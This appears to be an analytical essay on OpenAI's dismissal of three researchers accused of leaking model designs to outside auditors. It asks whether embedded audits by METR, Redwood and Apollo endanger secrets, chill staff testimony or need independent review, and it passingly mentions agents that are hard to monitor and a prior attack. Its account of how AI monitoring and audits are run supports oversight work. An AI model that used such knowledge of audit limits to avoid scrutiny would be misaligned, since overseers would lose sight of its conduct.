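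The proposal for embedded auditors didn't start with the three researchers, and OpenAI has not used the charges to argue against it. The research leader whose memo defended the dismissals "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. At a conference on 16 November, Altman said that outside opinions on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable", NPR reported. A company worried about its reputation might say that anyway, so it doesn't prove the recommendations are right. But OpenAI fired the researchers and still says it wants audits, which weakens the case for rejecting audits because of who asked for them.

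Good recommendations also don't clear the researchers. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) gives OpenAI's stated reason for the firings and then adds that the three "had been fighting to keep workings of AI systems visible". This pairing invites the reader to conclude that the campaign was the real reason. It may have been, but someone who campaigns for a good cause can still mishandle a document.

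The charges could reasonably affect whom OpenAI accepts as an auditor. The field is small, and its members know one another. If a researcher leaked designs because he thought safety mattered more than the company's secrets, OpenAI could fairly ask whether an auditor with the same outlook would do the same. That is a reason to vet auditors and control what they can take away, but a poor reason to have no auditors, since the company could also choose ones with a different outlook.

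### Do the charges show that audits endanger secrets?

In an agreed audit, a company can share a lot of secret material and still keep track of it. In METR's early 2026 study of four AI companies, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version after that.

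OpenAI reportedly suspected something quite different, that employees had decided for themselves what to tell an outsider and that some had used an app set to delete the messages. If designs did leave the company this way, OpenAI may never learn exactly which ones. But such leaks can happen whether or not a company has auditors. Ending the agreed audits would not stop employees from contacting outsiders privately, and might lead more of them to do so, because those who wanted outside advice would have no approved way to get it.

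Outside audits could themselves lead to unauthorized sharing, because they give staff and outsiders a reason to talk every day, and a conversation that starts within the agreed terms can drift outside them. Ryan Greenblatt, the reported recipient, had worked at OpenAI's offices as an investigator only weeks earlier. Korbak and Balesni already knew him before then, having written a paper with him in 2025, but the general worry is fair. It suggests that the rules should bind auditors as well as staff. For example, auditors could promise to report anything an employee sends them outside the approved channel. The November terms already come close to this for Apollo's team.

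METR's two security near-misses in the spring, which had nothing to do with the dismissals, support the claim that audits endanger secrets better than the allegation does.

Clearer rules would quite possibly have prevented the dispute in Korbak's case. With a written list of what he could tell METR, and through which app, he would have known what was allowed, and OpenAI would have had a definite standard to hold him to.

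Balesni's case is harder, because he says he did remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said much the same. By his account, as told in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he removed confidential information from a document before giving it to outside researchers, and OpenAI could point only to one line he had left in, about "planning for AGI in 2027-2028" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He and the company evidently disagreed about what was confidential. A rule to "remove anything sensitive" leaves that judgement to the employee, who then takes the blame for getting it wrong. Naming a person who must approve each document would be safer.

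No rule about outside contact would have helped Wang, who says her trouble began when the IT department failed to remove her access to an inbox. Such rules also would not stop a determined leaker, though they would make the breach easier to prove.

Approval also takes time. METR and Redwood had six days on site in the summer, and they would have lost much of the visit if every answer had taken a day to approve. This is presumably why the researchers ask in their letter for "high-bandwidth" contact as well as clear rules. A company could provide most of both by approving whole subjects in advance. For instance, staff might discuss the agents' behaviour freely on a recorded channel but need a signature before saying anything about model design. The recorded channel would have covered most of what METR and Redwood had agreed to study.

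### Do the dismissals keep staff from talking to auditors?

NPR quotes Wang as writing on X that the message to OpenAI's staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The research leader answered in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

That denial covers only half of Wang's warning. An employee deciding whether to speak frankly to an assessor also needs to know that working closely with an outside group is safe, and OpenAI's other statements don't settle that. In its public reply to the letter, the company denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported. But in its statement to NPR, OpenAI left open whether work with an outside evaluator had counted against the three researchers. Staff therefore can't tell which kind of contact, if any, was the problem.

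Whether the dismissals deter other staff depends more on what staff believe than on what happened. If OpenAI had fired someone for a serious leak and explained what it was, most employees would learn not to leak. An unexplained dismissal discourages them from doing anything that resembles what their colleague was doing, which in Korbak's case includes answering METR's questions. So the dismissals could weaken audits even if they were justified. OpenAI may have told its staff more than it has told the public, although Wang describes what people heard inside the company as "vague rumors".

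There is little direct evidence that staff are afraid. No current employee seems to have said so publicly, but this proves little, because anyone afraid to speak out would also be afraid to admit it. The claim comes from the three researchers, who had left a week before they made it but were evidently still hearing from people inside. Forlini saw signs of continuing controversy among OpenAI's staff, which at least suggests that they were still arguing about the firings.

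How much would it matter if they were? Suppose n employees know about a problem, and each would tell an auditor with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the auditor hears about it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The figures below are invented, but they show where fear does the most harm.

| Employees who know | Chance the auditor hears if p = 30% | Chance the auditor hears if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
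| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 79% |

An auditor will probably hear about a problem that many people know of, even if the workforce is nervous, but fear can almost completely hide a problem that only a few know of. The table probably overstates an auditor's chance of hearing about widely known problems, because colleagues tend to be afraid of the same things at the same time.

Some audits can do without interviews. METR and Redwood drew most of their findings about the agents from transcripts, which contain the same information whether or not employees are afraid to talk. Fear does more harm to an audit of staff decisions, such as the decision to let the test continue before the Hugging Face attack. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing", which auditors wouldn't know to look up themselves.

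The November terms may add to the problem. When Apollo Research asks OpenAI to attest to something an employee said, so that Apollo can publish it, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked, and in a team of five it may not be hard to guess who. Even an employee who trusted Apollo completely would still have reason to hold back. Letting assessors search records themselves would help, because they could follow up a tip without revealing that they had received one.

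### Were the dismissals a pretext for ending work with METR?

The researchers use the word "pretext" in two ways. Balesni calls the firings "pretextual", meaning that OpenAI hid its real reason for them. The letter warns that OpenAI might use the firings "as a pretext for stepping away from those partnerships". Balesni's claim remains hard to test from outside, but two months of events provide evidence about the letter's prediction.

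The part about METR was wrong. On 14 October, six days after the letter, METR published a proposal for a further assessment of AI monitoring. OpenAI's November announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, links to the proposal as work the two have provisionally agreed on. OpenAI also gave METR its largest reinforcement learning run to examine, which a company looking for an excuse to stop working with METR would be unlikely to do.

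The day after the letter, OpenAI said it was already finalising contracts with assessors, and such contracts usually take longer than a day to negotiate. At most, the letter probably made it harder for OpenAI to change its mind. It may still have kept OpenAI from dropping METR, which would have looked terrible after three former employees had publicly predicted it.

The researchers also feared that auditors would get "much more limited access and scope". Whether this came true depends on the comparison, since the assessors have less than Altman promised in September but METR has more than it had in August. For the prediction to be right, OpenAI would also have to have used the dismissals as an excuse for the limits. Constantin reported some of the main limits on 22 September, about a week before OpenAI fired anyone. When critics complained in November, OpenAI blamed the lack of standards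 for embedded evaluations. It doesn't appear to have cited the dismissals, so they don't seem to have served as an excuse.

The list of approved employees is harder to date, because it became public only in November and nothing public shows when OpenAI decided on it. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only "with whitelisted coworkers". A company that had just fired three people partly over outside contacts might well want such a list, but any company letting outsiders into its offices for the first time might well want one too.

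The dates also allow for the possibility that OpenAI had already decided to restrict its auditors and fired staff who would have pushed to give them more freedom. This would fit Balesni's view of why he lost his job. It fits Wang's case poorly, since she had no known part in the work with METR. The firings also gave Korbak a larger audience when he criticised the programme in November.

### Can OpenAI fairly judge a dispute about its own auditors?

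Companies often discipline employees for mishandling information, and nobody expects an outside judge to review each case. If a salesman sends a price list to a competitor, his employer has every reason to find out exactly what happened. The incentives are different when the outsider is there to check on the company, because OpenAI benefits if its staff are cautious with auditors, whether or not a particular employee did anything wrong. OpenAI also wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach, chose the punishment and decided what to tell the public. It may have done all of this fairly, but it has given outsiders no way to check.

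The Safety and Security Committee, which already hears disputes between OpenAI and Transluce, is the obvious body to review such a case. Transluce calls it "an independent oversight committee" of the nonprofit's board, but its independence is open to question. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned page by critics of the company, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, do not also sit on the board of the for-profit corporation. Both are on the committee. By that count, any other director on the committee also has duties to the company whose conduct the committee would be judging.

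Christiano would also be an awkward judge because METR grew out of an organisation he founded. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members, so some of them might be witnesses. The committee would also need management to give it the evidence. Mowshowitz inferred from Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal that OpenAI's human resources staff saw the company as in a hostile relationship with its own board. That account came from one former employee in 2024, and things may have changed since, but it is a reason not to assume that the committee would see all the evidence.

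The committee would still be a better judge than the managers who made the decision. An arbitrator would be better still, if OpenAI and its auditors had chosen one together before any dispute arose. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed such an arbitrator for disagreements over redactions, and the same person could hear cases about staff contact. The arbitrator could read the messages and policies in confidence and publish only a conclusion, so OpenAI wouldn't have to make its secrets public.

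### What holds either way

Outsiders can't yet tell whether the charges are true, so it helps to ask which conclusions about audits depend on them. Here, "true" means that at least one of the three knowingly gave an outsider details of OpenAI's model designs without permission, and "false" means that none of them did and that any rules they broke were ones OpenAI hadn't normally enforced.

If the charges are true, OpenAI had good grounds to fire whoever was responsible, but it had also let a very sensitive investigation go ahead without making sure it would have a record of what staff told outsiders. OpenAI would still have missed the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and Astra would be just as hard to monitor.

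If they are false, OpenAI fired people for doing their jobs in the same month that it promised auditors an employee's access. It would then need auditors more, because its own staff would have less reason to speak up. But an audit by invitation would be less trustworthy, since a company willing to punish contact with auditors might well try to influence their findings.

| Conclusion | If the charges are true | If the charges are false |
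|---|---|---|
| OpenAI needs outside auditors | Yes; the reasons have nothing to do with who leaked | Yes, and more urgently |
| Staff need written rules and a recorded channel for talking to auditors | Yes; these might have stopped the leak, or proved it | Yes; these might have protected the three |
| Someone outside management should review dismissals over contact with auditors | Yes; staff would have more reason to believe OpenAI | Yes; a reviewer could have reversed the decision |
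| Auditors should be able to search records as well as interview staff | Yes; unexplained firings frighten honest employees too | Yes; staff would have good reason to stay quiet |
| OpenAI should guard model designs more closely, even from auditors | Some support | No support from this case |
| Access for auditors should be a legal duty because OpenAI can't be trusted to grant it | Little support from this case | Strong support |

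The truth may well lie between the two. One researcher might have leaked a design while another only opened the wrong email, or all three might have broken real rules that OpenAI seldom enforced. The first four conclusions would hold in any of these cases, but the last two would depend on the details. People who already favour either of those two should be wary of citing the dismissals as proof.
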